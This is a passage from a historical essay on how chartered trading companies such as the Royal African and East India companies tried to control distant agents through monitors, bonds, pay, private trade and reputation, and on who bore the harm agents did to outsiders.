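The books balance, and anyone who counts the goods on the shelf will find the expected £300. London can catch the factor only with information from another source. If four other posts paid about £600 for the same number of similar furs, his £700 looks suspicious. He can answer, perhaps truthfully, that local hunters demanded more. If all five factors add £100, the comparison won't expose them, and an honest factor who joined them would look unusually good at his job because he reported paying less.

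The Royal African Company tried to address this problem by having several people record the same thing. On some ships, a factor and the captain both signed the sales book each night. The captain also had to check the goods from London against the invoice, because a short delivery at the start of a voyage could look like theft at the end. This works well if the people keeping the records are independent of each other, but shipmates may not be.

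### When the watcher joined in

The company expected its surgeons to stop captains from inventing deaths. One letter promised the surgeon twelve pence for each captive who arrived alive, but the factors could pay him only if he had certified the deaths. These terms were clearly meant to give him a reason to keep people alive and to count honestly.

When the company paid for the hire of a ship partly in captives, it valued each of them at about £18. A surgeon who falsely certified a captive's death lost one shilling, while the captain gained a person he could sell for about 360 times as much. The captain could therefore bribe the surgeon with many times the lost shilling and still keep nearly all the profit. The surgeon's only reasons to refuse were his conscience and the fear that someone else on board would talk.

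Using captains to watch factors had a similar weakness. In the honesty condition, captains' reports raised *p*, the chance that the company would catch a cheating factor, but only if the captains were willing to report him. Suppose a factor makes £200 a year by trading with the Ten Percenters, and each visiting captain will keep quiet for £50. The factor keeps £150 if one captain calls that year, but nothing if four do. The company's steady flow of ships was therefore an advantage, because it made collusion expensive.

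But a factor could offer a captain fast service instead of cash. Captains wanted to leave the coast quickly, and factors had a lot of influence over how soon a ship got its captives and supplies. A captain who reported a factor might also have to deal with him again on his next voyage. The factor would give up very little by serving the ship quickly, and owners who read about it in the captain's journal would take it for diligence.

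The company also tried to get reports that bypassed its senior factors. About 1700 it ordered one captain to tell all its employees on the coast to send letters home with him, and to describe in them how their superiors treated them. He had to swear to let nobody else see the letters. This gave junior employees a way to report a corrupt chief, though they might reasonably have worried about what would happen to them if the captain broke his oath. It also didn't help much when company men in different posts were partners, as James Phipps and William Baillie were in the 1710s, according to *James Phipps of the Royal African Company*.

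### The Dutch inspectors

The Dutch East India Company sent inspectors from home. In 1684 its directors appointed Hendrik Adriaan van Reede to investigate its posts in India and Ceylon, and told him to look especially hard at Bengal, which was notorious for corruption. Van Reede and his two colleagues could put officials on trial before the company's court at Batavia (Sur 2019, *Keeping corruption at bay*).

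Van Reede left the Netherlands in the winter of 1684 and reached Bengal in 1686, after stops at the Cape and in Ceylon. Anyone there who heard that he was coming had plenty of time to tidy his accounts. Van Reede still found enough evidence to accuse the company's director in Bengal, Nicolaas Schagen, of illegal trade, but he had to look beyond the account books and take evidence from other company officials and from local brokers, whom he was not supposed to trust.

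His reports led to two reforms. Employees had to swear an oath against corruption, which brought all possible offences under one heading. The company also appointed prosecutors called *independent fiscals*, one each in Ceylon, Bengal, Surat, Malacca, the Cape and the Coromandel Coast of south-east India. Fiscals ranked above the local governors and reported straight to the directors at home, so a governor could not simply order one to drop a case.

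In principle this was the strongest check any of these companies had, but Sur found that the fiscals soon became ineffective and that complaints of corruption soared in the early eighteenth century. Complaints can rise because inspectors are finding more, so they are a weak measure of corruption. But Sur also describes company officials in Bengal who grew so rich that people called them Dutch nabobs.

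The directors were part of the problem. Gaastra (1985), in *The Independent Fiscaals of the VOC*, argues that it is impossible to draw a sharp line between what the company's servants could and could not do overseas. The directors banned private trade to protect the monopoly, yet they also gave good posts in Asia to their own relatives and clients. A fiscal who took the rules literally might therefore have to report a director's relative or client to that same director.

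## Did bonds keep distant agents honest?

Catching a dishonest agent achieves little if the agent has nothing to lose. A young clerk leaving for India often owned very little, so the English East India Company made him promise to behave and had wealthier people promise to pay if he did not.

### The covenant and the bond

FIBIS's *Bonds, Covenants, Indentures and Obligations, etc*, a guide for people tracing ancestors in British India, prints the standard wording. The *covenant* listed the servant's promises about his conduct. The bond secured those promises with money, usually pledged by two *sureties*, people of good reputation who agreed to pay if he broke them.

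The signers of the bond declared that they already owed the Company a fixed amount, the *penal sum*. A condition cancelled the debt if the servant did his job "Faithfully, Honestly, Diligently and Carefully" and kept everything in the covenant. They signed jointly and severally, which let the Company demand the full amount from any one of them. They also bound their heirs and executors, so a signer's death did not end the debt.

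Suppose a clerk at Surat, in western India, is bonded for £500, sells £300 of the Company's cloth and keeps the money. Someone has to notice the theft and send London evidence that will persuade a court, such as a warehouse book or a witness willing to make the voyage. The Company must then show that he broke a promise in the covenant. It sues whichever signer is easiest to find, most likely a surety in London, who has to pay and then try to recover the money from the clerk and the other surety. The bond's wording made the whole £500 due on any breach, but English courts came to allow only the actual loss, here £300. The penal sum of £500 therefore became a limit, and the sureties would have owed no more than that even if the clerk had stolen £2,000.

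How hard it was to prove a breach depended partly on the covenant's wording. A judge in London could hardly tell whether a factor had bought pepper "carefully". A covenant from the 1770s was much more precise. It forbade servants to accept land, money or jewels from Indian rulers or their ministers, even through a middleman. The Company did not have to show that a present had influenced anyone. The covenant also treated any present as received on the Company's behalf, so the Company could claim it. But the Company still had to find out about the present, and the most likely witnesses were the giver and the recipient. A ruler who had paid under pressure got nothing back under this clause, because the money went to the Company.

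### Large beside a salary, small beside a fortune

*A Calendar of The Court Minutes etc., of The East India Company* records that in November 1671 the East India Company approved sureties for several new *writers*, its junior clerks, with security of £500 for each writer. Not long before, according to an earlier volume, *A Calendar of The Court Minutes etc*, a haberdasher and a milliner had put up £1,000 for Thomas Kennon, a writer at Surat.

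The bonds were large compared with the Company's pay. Minutes on British History Online record that in the 1630s John Hunter "thankfully accepted" 200 marks a year, about £133, as a senior factor. A writer's £500 bond was nearly four times that.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary of a senior factor, 1630s | £133 a year |
| Bond for a writer, 1671 | £500 |
| Bond for Thomas Kennon, writer at Surat, about 1670 | £1,000 |
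| Salary of a Calcutta councillor, 1760s | £350 a year |
| Clive's lowest estimate of a councillor's salt profits, 1760s | £7,000 a year |

The bonds were small compared with what a senior man could make by disobeying orders. A councillor who forfeited £1,000 would have lost about seven weeks of his salt profits. The comparison is rough, since the bonds and the salt profits are almost a century apart and a councillor may have given a larger bond than a writer. £500 may have been plenty for a new writer with little to steal. But his opportunities grew as he rose, so the Company needed a bigger bond at each promotion to keep the same hold on him.

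The Company asked for different sums from different people. Records indexed by FIBIS show that it took a £2,000 bond in 1816 for a free merchant, a private trader with its permission to work in India, and a £500 bond in 1817 for a free mariner.

### What the sureties added

A surety's signature gave the Company information about a recruit. A haberdasher who thought a neighbor's son had a 2 per cent chance of forfeiting £500 would expect to lose £10 by signing, and he might do it as a favor. If he thought the chance was 20 per cent, he would expect to lose £100 and would probably refuse. The Company benefited from his judgment without having to investigate the boy.

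Many sureties seem to have been relatives. Robert Smyth junior's were a grocer and Robert Smyth, a gentleman of High Holborn, and Thomas Kennon's included a haberdasher named William Kennon. A father may sign for a son he has doubts about, while an honest boy from a poor family may find nobody to sign for him. Ruderman and van Waijenburg note that only people of a certain standing could afford the Royal African Company's bonds, and they regard this as a way of selecting factors. It selected them for wealth, which is a poor guide to honesty, though a man with property did have more to lose.

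Sureties also had a reason to monitor the agent, but a surety in London got his news of Surat from the same ships as the Company and could do no more than reprimand the agent by letter. Family loyalty may have been a better deterrent, because a clerk willing to steal from the Company might still have hesitated to ruin a father who had stood surety for him.

In the honesty condition, a forfeited bond deters the agent only if he expects to repay his sureties or cares what happens to them. The Company could collect £500 from the grocer either way. A clerk with no money and no affection for the grocer would lose nothing, so the bond would compensate the Company without deterring him.

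### The company's archive and Baillie's letterbook

Ruderman and van Waijenburg compare the Royal African Company's bonds to a tenant's deposit, since the factor got his money back if he behaved well. A company that already holds the cash doesn't have to collect it from anyone. The East India Company's bond form was weaker in this respect because its signers only promised to pay.

*Bonding and the Agency Problem* (Carlos, 1994) gives the most favorable account of bonds, drawing on the Royal African Company's archives for 1672 to 1691. Carlos found a fully functioning market in bonds for managers and concluded that the company had designed its contracts well. In Carlos's view, historians had greatly overstated how far managers served themselves. Carlos saw more of a problem at head office, where a structure imposed by the charter kept superiors and subordinates from building trust.

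Hejeebu thought bonds did little in the East India Company, which can be true even if they mattered in the Royal African Company. A servant dismissed by the East India Company lost a lawful and often very profitable private trade, so a bond added little to the threat of dismissal. The Royal African Company allowed private trade only until 1680, and Ruderman and van Waijenburg report that service in Africa was never a great way to make a fortune. A factor there had less to lose from dismissal, so the bond mattered more, although he also had a high chance of dying before anyone could sue him.

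The company also used bonds to stop its agents from helping *interlopers*, English merchants who broke its monopoly. Norton (2015), in *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*, notes that interloping continued anyway. This is weak evidence against the bonds, because interlopers traded from their own ships along the coast and didn't need a company factor's help. The company's eventual failure is also weak evidence, since Norton also blames expensive forts and planters' unpaid debts. The losses from the company's African warehouses are a bigger problem for Carlos's view. Norton reports that most of the goods recorded there had decayed or been stolen. Some of the thieves may have been outsiders, but the losses occurred during the period Carlos studied.

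In *A Secret Triangle Trade*, Mitchell (2020) found more direct evidence of cheating. James Phipps ran all the company's trade in West Africa until it recalled him in 1723, partly because of allegations that he was trading for himself. Earlier researchers had dismissed the allegations and taken the company's bonds as a sign that joint-stock companies traded efficiently. Mitchell compared the secret letterbook of William Baillie, the company's chief at Whydah, with the papers of Humphry Morice, the leading independent slave trader in London.

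Phipps and Baillie together obtained European and Asian goods from both the company and its main competitor, Morice, and exchanged them for enslaved Africans. They then sold these people to ships from Brazil or to the company, which could pay its own employees for captives they had bought with its goods. *James Phipps of the Royal African Company* reports that Phipps called this "renting the trade of Whidah", although the company in London knew nothing about it.

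Morice lost heavily when Baillie died deep in debt to him. Morice required bonds from his own captains, paid them salaries and let them trade a little for themselves, according to *The Prince of Slavers*, Corpuz's (2023) review of Mitchell's book of the same name. Baillie's death shows another weakness of bonds. If an agent dies owing more than he owns, a company can collect only what his sureties can pay.

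Phipps and Baillie traded after the company had lost its monopoly, when cheating was easier, so a bond large enough to deter a factor in 1680 could have been far too small by 1715. If so, Carlos and Mitchell describe different conditions and don't necessarily disagree.

They do disagree about how much to trust the company's own records. The London archive holds evidence of the cheating that head office knew about or suspected. Baillie kept his private business in a separate book, and historians who had not used it cleared Phipps. The factors of 1672 to 1691 may look honest for the same reason. Carlos makes a good case that the company wrote sensible contracts, but a weaker one that factors kept to them. Mitchell's evidence covers one group of traders, so it doesn't show how many others cheated. A count of how often the company sued on its bonds, and how much it recovered, would be more useful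 than either.

### Privateers and the people they captured

The companies' bonds protected only the companies. If a Company servant cheated a Bengali weaver, the weaver could not claim on the servant's bond, because the signers had promised to pay only the Company. Governments gave outsiders more protection through the bonds they used when licensing *privateers*, private ships that captured enemy vessels for profit. A privateer might seize the wrong ship, such as one belonging to a neutral merchant.

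When the United States declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812, Congress authorized the President to license privateers. Eight days later, *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods* set out the terms. Applicants for a license, called a letter of marque, had to describe the ship, its force and its intended crew, and name every owner. The owners and the commander then gave the government a bond for $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men. They promised to obey the law, the country's treaties and their instructions, and to pay for any damage they did in breach of them.

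The bond needed at least two sureties with no interest in the ship. This was sensible, because a claim large enough to bankrupt one owner might bankrupt his partners too.

When the commander signed the bond, a customs officer gave him written instructions. James Monroe, the secretary of state, signed a copy that went to George Taylor, captain of the *Amiable*.

A privateer did not own a captured ship until a *prize court* ruled the capture lawful. He had to bring the ship into an American or friendly port and put his case to the court before unloading or selling anything. If he won, half the prize went to his ship's owners and half to its crew, unless they had agreed otherwise in writing. *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque*, passed in January 1813, required a marshal to sell prizes condemned by American courts at public auction within sixty days.

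If the privateer had seized the ship without just cause, the court could order him to return all or part of the property. If he lacked even probable cause, or otherwise behaved unreasonably, the court could also award damages against the owners, the commander and the privateer's ship.

The privateering system dealt with the problem of proof much better than the companies' bonds did. Phipps and Baillie made money as long as nobody in London knew what they were doing. A privateer could not lawfully sell his prize until he had brought it before a judge, so he had to submit the capture to review to get paid.

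A privateer could still rob a ship at sea and let it go. The Act tried to prevent this by making the commander keep a journal of the ships he met and the prizes he took, and swear to it when he reached port. His ship could not sail again until he had handed the journal over. If he kept no journal or deliberately falsified it, he could forfeit $1,000, and the informer, who might be one of his sailors, would get $500. By comparison, the surgeon on a Royal African Company ship had been offered a shilling for each captive who survived.

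Suppose a privateer with 160 men wrongly seizes a neutral ship and causes a loss of $30,000. The bond covers at most $10,000, but the Act also makes the owners, the commander and the ship liable for damages, so the victim can pursue them for the other $20,000. The bond doesn't cap what the owners owe, and it provides the victim with some money if they are bankrupt.

The victim still had to make his case in a foreign court, often in the privateer's own country. The American government also collected import duties on captured goods, so it had a small financial interest in the captures. The Act is evidence of how Congress meant the system to work, but it doesn't show how often victims were paid.

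### What a bond needs

For a bond to work, the claimant must be able to prove a breach, the sum must matter to the agent, and somebody within reach of a court must be able to pay. A weakness in any one of these can make the bond ineffective, even if the others are strong. If a company has a 40 per cent chance of proving a theft and then a 50 per cent chance of finding a signer who can pay, it recovers an average of only £200 per theft on a £1,000 bond.

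Suppose the agent stands to gain £1,000, has no post worth keeping, and will have to repay his sureties whatever they lose. At those odds the bond would have to be £5,000 to deter him. But raising the penal sum makes it harder to find anyone who can pay it. If the sureties are two haberdashers with £800 between them, and the agent has nothing, a £5,000 bond is worth at most £800.

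## What did pay, private trade and reputation achieve?

Under a bond, an agent risks losing a fixed sum. He can lose much more if he has a good post, so a principal who can't watch him has a reason to make the post worth keeping. Some companies did this with pay and promotion. Others let their agents trade on their own account, and some merchants may have relied on one another to shun anyone who cheated.

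### Pay and promotion on Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company had few independent witnesses at its fur posts. Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas argued in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990) that the company still reduced cheating through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure among employees that suited its aims.

High pay can discourage cheating by giving an agent more to lose. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chief of a post earns £100 a year, £60 more than he could earn at home, and expects to serve another ten years. Dismissal would cost him £600. If the company catches cheats a quarter of the time, his expected loss from cheating is £150, so he has no financial reason to cheat for less.

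The prospect of promotion has a similar effect on junior employees, even if the company pays them no more than they could earn elsewhere. A clerk with an even chance of becoming chief stands to lose £300 on average if the company dismisses him. But this only keeps him honest if he believes that honest work will get him promoted. If the directors give the best posts to their nephews, he has much less to lose.

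Company culture is harder to measure. A man who joined as a boy and lives among colleagues who despise theft may turn down a gain that would tempt someone else. Such attitudes are also hard to find in an archive, because a company's letters are better evidence of what it told its employees to value than of what they valued.

Other historians saw less success. Jones and Ville, whom Erikson and Bearman quote, wrote in 1996 that the histories of the chartered companies, including Hudson's Bay, "provide abundant evidence of persistent opportunism". Employees might have stolen even more if the company had paid them less, so this evidence doesn't settle whether good pay worked. But good pay is expensive, because a company has to give the extra £60 to honest men as well as to those who would otherwise steal.

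### Letting servants trade for themselves

The East India Company let its servants earn a good income, mostly through private trade rather than Company pay. By the 1660s it increasingly accepted that it could not stop them from trading on their own account, according to Ruef's review of a book by Emily Erikson (*Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, 2015). The Company gave them larger allowances for private trade and left them the *country trade*, the trade between Asian ports, but kept its claim to a monopoly on much of the trade between Britain and Asia.

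Hejeebu argued that private trade made dismissal a serious threat, because a servant used the Company's resources in his own business and would lose them if it dismissed him.

Suppose a servant earns £50 a year more in salary than he could get elsewhere. He also makes £1,000 a year from private trade, but would make only £200 without the Company's warehouses, contacts and protection. Dismissal would cost him £850 a year, or £4,250 if he has five years left. If the Company catches cheats a quarter of the time, the threat of dismissal outweighs any gain from cheating up to about £1,060. If he had only the extra salary to lose, it would outweigh a gain of only about £62.

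Dismissal was also easier to use than a bond, because the Company did not have to prove a breach in court to dismiss a servant whose cloth was repeatedly poor.

Private trade also gave a servant new ways to cheat. An agent who does two jobs tends to put more effort into the one that pays him better, which economists call a *multi-task problem*. A servant buying cotton cloth for both the Company and himself could keep the best pieces, or use the Company's money to buy his own. Erikson and Bearman report that factors did "borrow" company funds for private ventures. The threat of dismissal therefore had to deter more cheating than if the servant had no business of his own.

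The Company tried to keep its employees' private trade separate from its own by making them swear not to trade in the commodities it kept for itself. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, described this oath and the bond that went with it. He wrote of how people had kept the oath: "let their own consciences be the judge". Erikson and Bearman note that Barlow himself later traded privately.

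The risk of death was one reason the post was less valuable than these figures suggest. Erikson and Bearman cite mortality of 15 to 20 per cent per sailing season. At 20 per cent, a man who stayed in the service would die, on average, in his fifth season, so a fortune promised in ten years' time was worth much less to him.

A dismissed English servant might also find work with a competitor. *Private Enterprise and the China Trade* (von Brescius, 2022) follows British traders who moved between the East India companies of different countries. One of them, Charles Irvine, went to Canton in 1736 as a supercargo for the Swedish company. A dismissed servant who could do the same would keep at least part of his income.

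### Why would other merchants refuse to hire a cheat?

A merchant with a small business could not threaten an agent with the loss of a career. An agent he dismissed for cheating could work for someone else, unless other merchants also refused to hire him.

The economic historian Avner Greif thinks the Maghribi traders used reputation to control their agents. The Maghribis were Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. In a 1989 article, Greif described a *coalition* whose members hired only one another as agents and agreed never to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

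In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) argues that a merchant would turn away a capable agent for cheating someone else because an agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose, and so must be paid more to stay honest.

Suppose an agent can gain £100 by cheating and would be caught half the time. To stay honest, he must stand to lose at least £200 if caught. An agent with a good name can expect ten years of work, with one merchant or another, so £20 a year more than he could earn outside the trade is enough. A known cheat can count only on his current employer. If that job is likely to last four years before bankruptcy or a change in trade ends it, he needs an extra £50 a year. A merchant must therefore pay him £30 a year more than an agent with a good name to keep him honest.

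This gives merchants a selfish reason to join the boycott, even if they don't feel sorry for the victim or think the cheat is a worse man than other agents. But the boycott works only if merchants expect others to join it. If they expect only the injured merchant to care, the cheat can easily find other work, and nobody else has a reason to avoid him. Greif argues that the Maghribis expected a collective response, and that merchants in twelfth-century Genoa relied more on courts and on an agent's wish to keep his present employer.

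Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, found no evidence that the coalition had existed. They worked from the same source as Greif, thousands of papers stored by a synagogue in Fustat. They pointed out that the traders recorded business agreements in court, sued one another before Jewish judges and sometimes turned to the Muslim authorities. They also doubted that news travelled fast enough for a boycott. In one case, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem who had been dead for a year.

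Much of the dispute is about five cases in the letters. In 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abun. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that the letter didn't mention Sicily, that the accusation might have concerned an inheritance, and that Abun referred to something said in a court. They found only one correspondent who stopped answering Abun, and the two were doing business again within four years.

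Greif answered that the word they read as a law court could mean any place where people gathered. He also quoted another letter, in which Abun complained that nobody in those lands would "partner up in trading opportunities". Greif's answer about Sicily was weaker. He argued that Abun's correspondent in Alexandria, who had family in Sicily, would surely have told them.

Greif's best case comes from about 1040, when Ya'qub, a merchant in Fustat, accused his agent Yahya in Tunisia of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people had turned against him and that his debtors were withholding payment. Edwards and Ogilvie thought this hostility had more to do with debts to his father's estate than with his work as an agent. Greif identified Yahya's main opponent in the letter as Ya'qub, under another name.

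After appealing to a court several times without success, Ya'qub threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yahya's conduct. This suggests that court proceedings and gossip worked together, and Greif accepts that courts helped to make cheating public.

Greif found only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in all the scholarship that his critics cited. He also counted six to ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents. This fits his theory, because an outsider who did not expect other Maghribis to hire him had less reason to protect his reputation. In Genoa, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 per cent of what went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The comparison is rough, since the Maghribi figure counts only Muslims, while the Genoese one includes anyone from outside Genoa.

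According to Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the traders' main way of enforcing contracts in their 2008 work, but by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to say how important it was. In their published article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they still denied that there had been a coalition, but accepted that some of the traders had formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements.

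The letters are good evidence that an accused agent could lose business with people he had never wronged. Slow news does not seriously weaken this evidence, because a merchant only had to hear about a theft before he hired the thief. The evidence that the whole community would shut a man out is much weaker. Abun's case is one of the clearest, and even he seems to have kept at least some of his contacts.

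### Captains who missed the season

The English East India Company needed a coalition less, because its monopoly made it the only lawful English employer in the trade. But it had trouble dismissing its ships' captains. It leased its ships, and the owners could sell the captain's post, which a captain could also leave to his heirs. The Company did not fully reform this system until the 1780s.

The Company wanted ships to stay in Asia for about six months and leave in time to round the Cape of Good Hope. It gave officers and seamen cargo space to trade their own goods between Asian ports. Because a longer stay let captains trade more, many deliberately missed the sailing season and had to wait for the next one.

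Erikson and Bearman studied how these captains affected the pattern of trade. For each four-year period between 1601 and 1833, they drew a network with a point for every port and an arrow for every trip between two ports. In the early 1720s, for example, the *Prince Augustus* traded at Mokha, on the Red Sea, and along the west coast of India, while the *Lyell* went to Batavia and China. The two ships had no Asian port in common, so their routes formed separate pieces of the network until the *Princess Amelia* visited ports on both routes and joined them.

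Captains did not record in the Company's books when they traded for themselves at its expense, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and doubled back to a port it had already visited. They excluded ships that only went back and forth between two ports, because the Company sometimes hired ships out for such trips. By this measure, they counted 288 private-trade voyages out of 1,070 between 1680 and 1764.

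When Erikson and Bearman removed these voyages from the network, it broke into two pieces in the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728. In the first period, the break was between India and Indonesia. The network held together better when they instead removed the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. They repeated the comparison with 2,200 simulated networks and got similar results. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to reach a port new to the Company.

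They concluded that captains trading for themselves had linked previously separate markets. News of prices could travel along the new routes, and a merchant who couldn't get goods in one region had a better chance of finding them in another.

The comparison somewhat favors the private traders, because Erikson and Bearman identified them partly by their long, roundabout routes. Such a voyage usually includes more trips between ports than a direct one, so leaving it out removes more links from the network. The result is good evidence that wandering ships connected the regions, but it doesn't establish why each captain wandered.

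The network also includes only the Company's voyages. Gujarati, Armenian and other merchants sailed these seas too, so two regions could have traded with each other even if no Company ship linked them. Prices would be better evidence that markets had become integrated, as they were for the cotton trade after the Atlantic telegraph cable, but Erikson and Bearman did not compare prices between ports.

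### Who gained from the disobedience, and who paid?

The English company started with about a tenth of the Dutch company's capital, but by the 1720s and 1730s its share price and trade were doing much better, according to Ruef. It also moved more readily from spices into cotton, tea and coffee.

It is harder to say how much of this success came from disobedience, since the Company had allowed its employees to take part in the country trade and objected only to the delay. Captains might have discovered many of the same ports if they had traded on the way and come home on time. They may also have gone where trade was already growing, in which case their voyages were partly a result of the growth.

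According to Ruef's account of Erikson's book, ships spent three or four months in an average port, which gave their crews plenty of time to hear about other markets. Erikson estimated that captains chose nearly half of their ports using information from other crews and less than a fifth because of formal orders. Ruef thinks this may understate the role of orders, because London often named a whole region and Erikson counted such an order only if the captain went to the largest English post there. Ruef also points out that the book doesn't compare English routes with Dutch ones, which would have tested more directly whether captains' freedom explains the difference between the companies.

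The directors may have tolerated private trade on purpose. Von Brescius argues that the East India companies deliberately left their monopolies incomplete, and that private trade "both undermined and underpinned Company fortunes". Erikson and Bearman doubt a narrower version of this idea, that the English directors secretly welcomed the delays it caused, because the directors kept complaining about late ships and offered bonuses to captains who returned on time. Both accounts can be true if the directors were glad to let captains trade but didn't want them to stay an extra year.

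The Company had good reason to complain, because it owed a ship's owners a fee called *demurrage* when the ship came back late. Erikson and Bearman cite an estimate that these fees may have come to as much as 36 per cent of the profits in a sailing season. The captain kept the profit from the extra year and paid none of the fee, so if he could make £2,000 by staying, he had reason to stay even if the fee was £3,000. The shipowners collected the fee, and could probably sell a captain's post for more if it came with a profitable private trade, so they had little reason to prefer punctual captains.

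Other people could suffer much more. In November 1752 Henry Kent left England for Bengal as captain of the *Dragon*. On an earlier voyage he had called at a port, probably on or near Borneo, that no other Company voyage had reached. This time he went to Madagascar, where he stayed from April to July, exchanged guns and alcohol for captives and had slave quarters built on his ship. He took on 74 enslaved people, plus 71 more from another Company ship, and put down a small revolt. The Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent then traded around the Bay of Bengal and on to Sumatra, missed the sailing season and kept the ship away for another year.

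Kent's voyage counts in the network as a useful link between Africa, India and Indonesia. Erikson and Bearman do not know what he did with the captives.

### Watching Dutch sailors

The Dutch East India Company tried to keep the country trade for itself and to control it from Batavia. Erikson and Bearman think this gave its officials there too much power and made the company slow to enter new markets, especially direct trade with China. They also think English captains found opportunities that officials in Batavia missed.

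The difference in policy was less clear in practice, because the Dutch company, like the English one, allowed some private trade and tried to stop the rest. *Private Income* (2023), a chapter on Dutch company commanders, calls their private trade "a perfectly normal practice" and describes the official rules for it. The company also prosecuted some offenders, and Ekama's *Courting conflict* (2018) has a chapter on lawsuits over the proceeds of illegal private trade.

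*Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) uses desertion to study how well the Dutch company kept control under different policies, drawing on the personnel records of more than half a million seafarers between 1700 and 1796. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company treated private trade as something its chain of command should control, but social ties among the men worked better when it put private trade above the chain of command.

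One plausible reason is that an officer with his own cargo to sell has less time to watch his crew, and less authority if he is breaking the rules himself. A sailor might still stay because he didn't want to abandon his friends. But such friendships don't always benefit the principal, since they could also help shipmates hide smuggling.

Desertion is useful to measure because a missing sailor is easy to notice, whereas a false price or a secret cargo may never appear in the records. But the study provides only limited evidence about cheating, because a man who stayed with his ship until it returned to Amsterdam might have been smuggling throughout the voyage.

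### When could a principal tolerate an agent's own business?

Private trade suited the English Company best when its servants traded in markets it had chosen to leave. A factor who shipped cotton from Surat to another Asian port was no longer competing with his employer, and what he learned about prices could help him buy for the Company. He also had a valuable business to lose if the Company dismissed him.

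The salt trade in Bengal was different because the directors had forbidden it. The trade made the servants' posts more valuable, but the threat of dismissal was weak as long as the senior officials who should have reported them shared in the profits.

Captains and the Company could both gain from a new port, but they disagreed about how long a ship should stay in Asia. A captain who had bought his post from the shipowner also had less to fear from the Company than a factor did. Once the Company gained more control over its captains in the later eighteenth century, its ships visited fewer ports and wandered less between them.

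## Who paid when company agents harmed outsiders?

The East India Company lost money when its captains were late, so it had a reason to discipline them. It had no such reason to protect the 145 captives whom Henry Kent took aboard the *Dragon* at Madagascar, because their suffering did not cause it any financial loss.

An agent abroad can fail by defying his principal, as the late captains did, or by harming outsiders while making his principal richer. Suppose two factors work for the same company, each under a £500 bond.

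| | First factor sells £1,000 of the company's cloth and keeps the money | Second factor takes £1,000 of cloth from weavers by force and sends it to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the company | Loses £1,000 | Gains £1,000 |
| What a good audit finds | Missing cloth | Suspiciously cheap cloth |
| What the company can recover on the bond | £500 | Nothing, because it lost nothing |
| Loss to the weavers | None | £1,000 |

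The directors may learn from the audit exactly how the second factor got his cloth. But if they return the cloth they lose £1,000, and if they dismiss him they lose a profitable employee.

The weavers could change the directors' calculation by suing the company, if they could reach a court. If one robbery in ten leads to a successful claim for the value of the cloth, the company pays an average of £100 for every £1,000 it takes. The court would have to award ten times the loss in each successful claim to remove the profit.

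The English Company faced a version of this argument early. Its minutes of an examination of one of its men, Adam Denton (on British History Online), concern a junk taken at Patani, in what is now Thailand, and money taken from a fort. They record the view that if the Company was "content to enjoy the benefit", it must "sustain the loss".

People whom the chartered companies harmed overseas usually needed a court or government willing to take up their case. Some other outsiders had better protection. Maritime law let people injured by a ship claim ahead of its suppliers, and American privateers posted bonds that covered wrongful captures.

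### Amboyna and an island off Sumatra

In 1623 Herman van Speult, the Dutch East India Company's governor at Amboyna, in what is now Indonesia, suspected the English merchants there of plotting with Japanese soldiers to seize his fort. His men tortured the suspects until they confessed. He then executed ten Englishmen and about ten others, most of them Japanese.

The Dutch argued that the governor had jurisdiction and that the men had admitted a conspiracy. No court had authority over both companies, so the English complaint went to diplomats, who got little for it until England had fought a war with the Dutch. Under the peace treaty of 1654, arbitrators considered both companies' claims for losses in the East. The English company asked for about £2.7 million and the Dutch for about £2.9 million. Thirty-one years after the executions, the arbitrators awarded the English company £85,000 and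 the heirs of the executed Englishmen £3,615, or about £360 for each man. No government had made a claim for the families of the Japanese soldiers.

Thomas Skinner, a London merchant, could at least complain in his own country. According to *History of Chartered Trade Companies*, he had traded in Asia during a short period when the English Company's monopoly was not in force, and said he had bought an island from the king of Jambi in Sumatra. The Company's men seized his ship and goods, assaulted him, and drove him from his house and the island.

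Skinner petitioned the House of Lords. The judges advised the Lords that the ordinary courts could compensate him for the ship and goods, but not for the house and island. The Lords therefore heard the whole case themselves and awarded him £5,000. In *Proceedings in Parliament (1668-81)*, the Lords defend the award as lawful and call Skinner "a person highly oppressed and injured".

Several members of the House of Commons belonged to the Company and would have had to contribute. According to Grey's *Debates in 1668*, Sir Robert Atkins argued that the Company had no common stock, so any levy on it would fall on each Company member personally. Others had the better objection that the Lords had acted as a court of first instance without a jury, and that nobody could appeal their decision.

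One member, Vaughan, rejected the Company's liability. Even if a factor in the Indies had killed a hundred people, he said, that did not concern a member in London: "As if my man should beat a man in Cornwall". Chief Justice Holt took the opposite view of employers' liability 23 years later. Another member, Waller, had already pointed out that English law made people pay for wrongs they had not committed. A man who was robbed could sue the *hundred*, the local district, and Waller asked whether a member of Parliament who lived there should escape paying his share.

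The Commons ordered Skinner's arrest, and the Lords ordered the arrest of Sir Samuel Barnardiston, a senior officer of the Company. The king eventually persuaded both Houses to strike the proceedings, including the judgment in Skinner's favor, from their journals.

Skinner may not have deserved the full £5,000. Paley (2017), in *Peers, Politics and the Price of Pepper*, examined his claims and concluded that he was something of a fantasist and an unscrupulous opportunist. But the Commons rejected his case because they objected to the Lords hearing it at all, not because they disbelieved him.

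### The killings on the *Zong*

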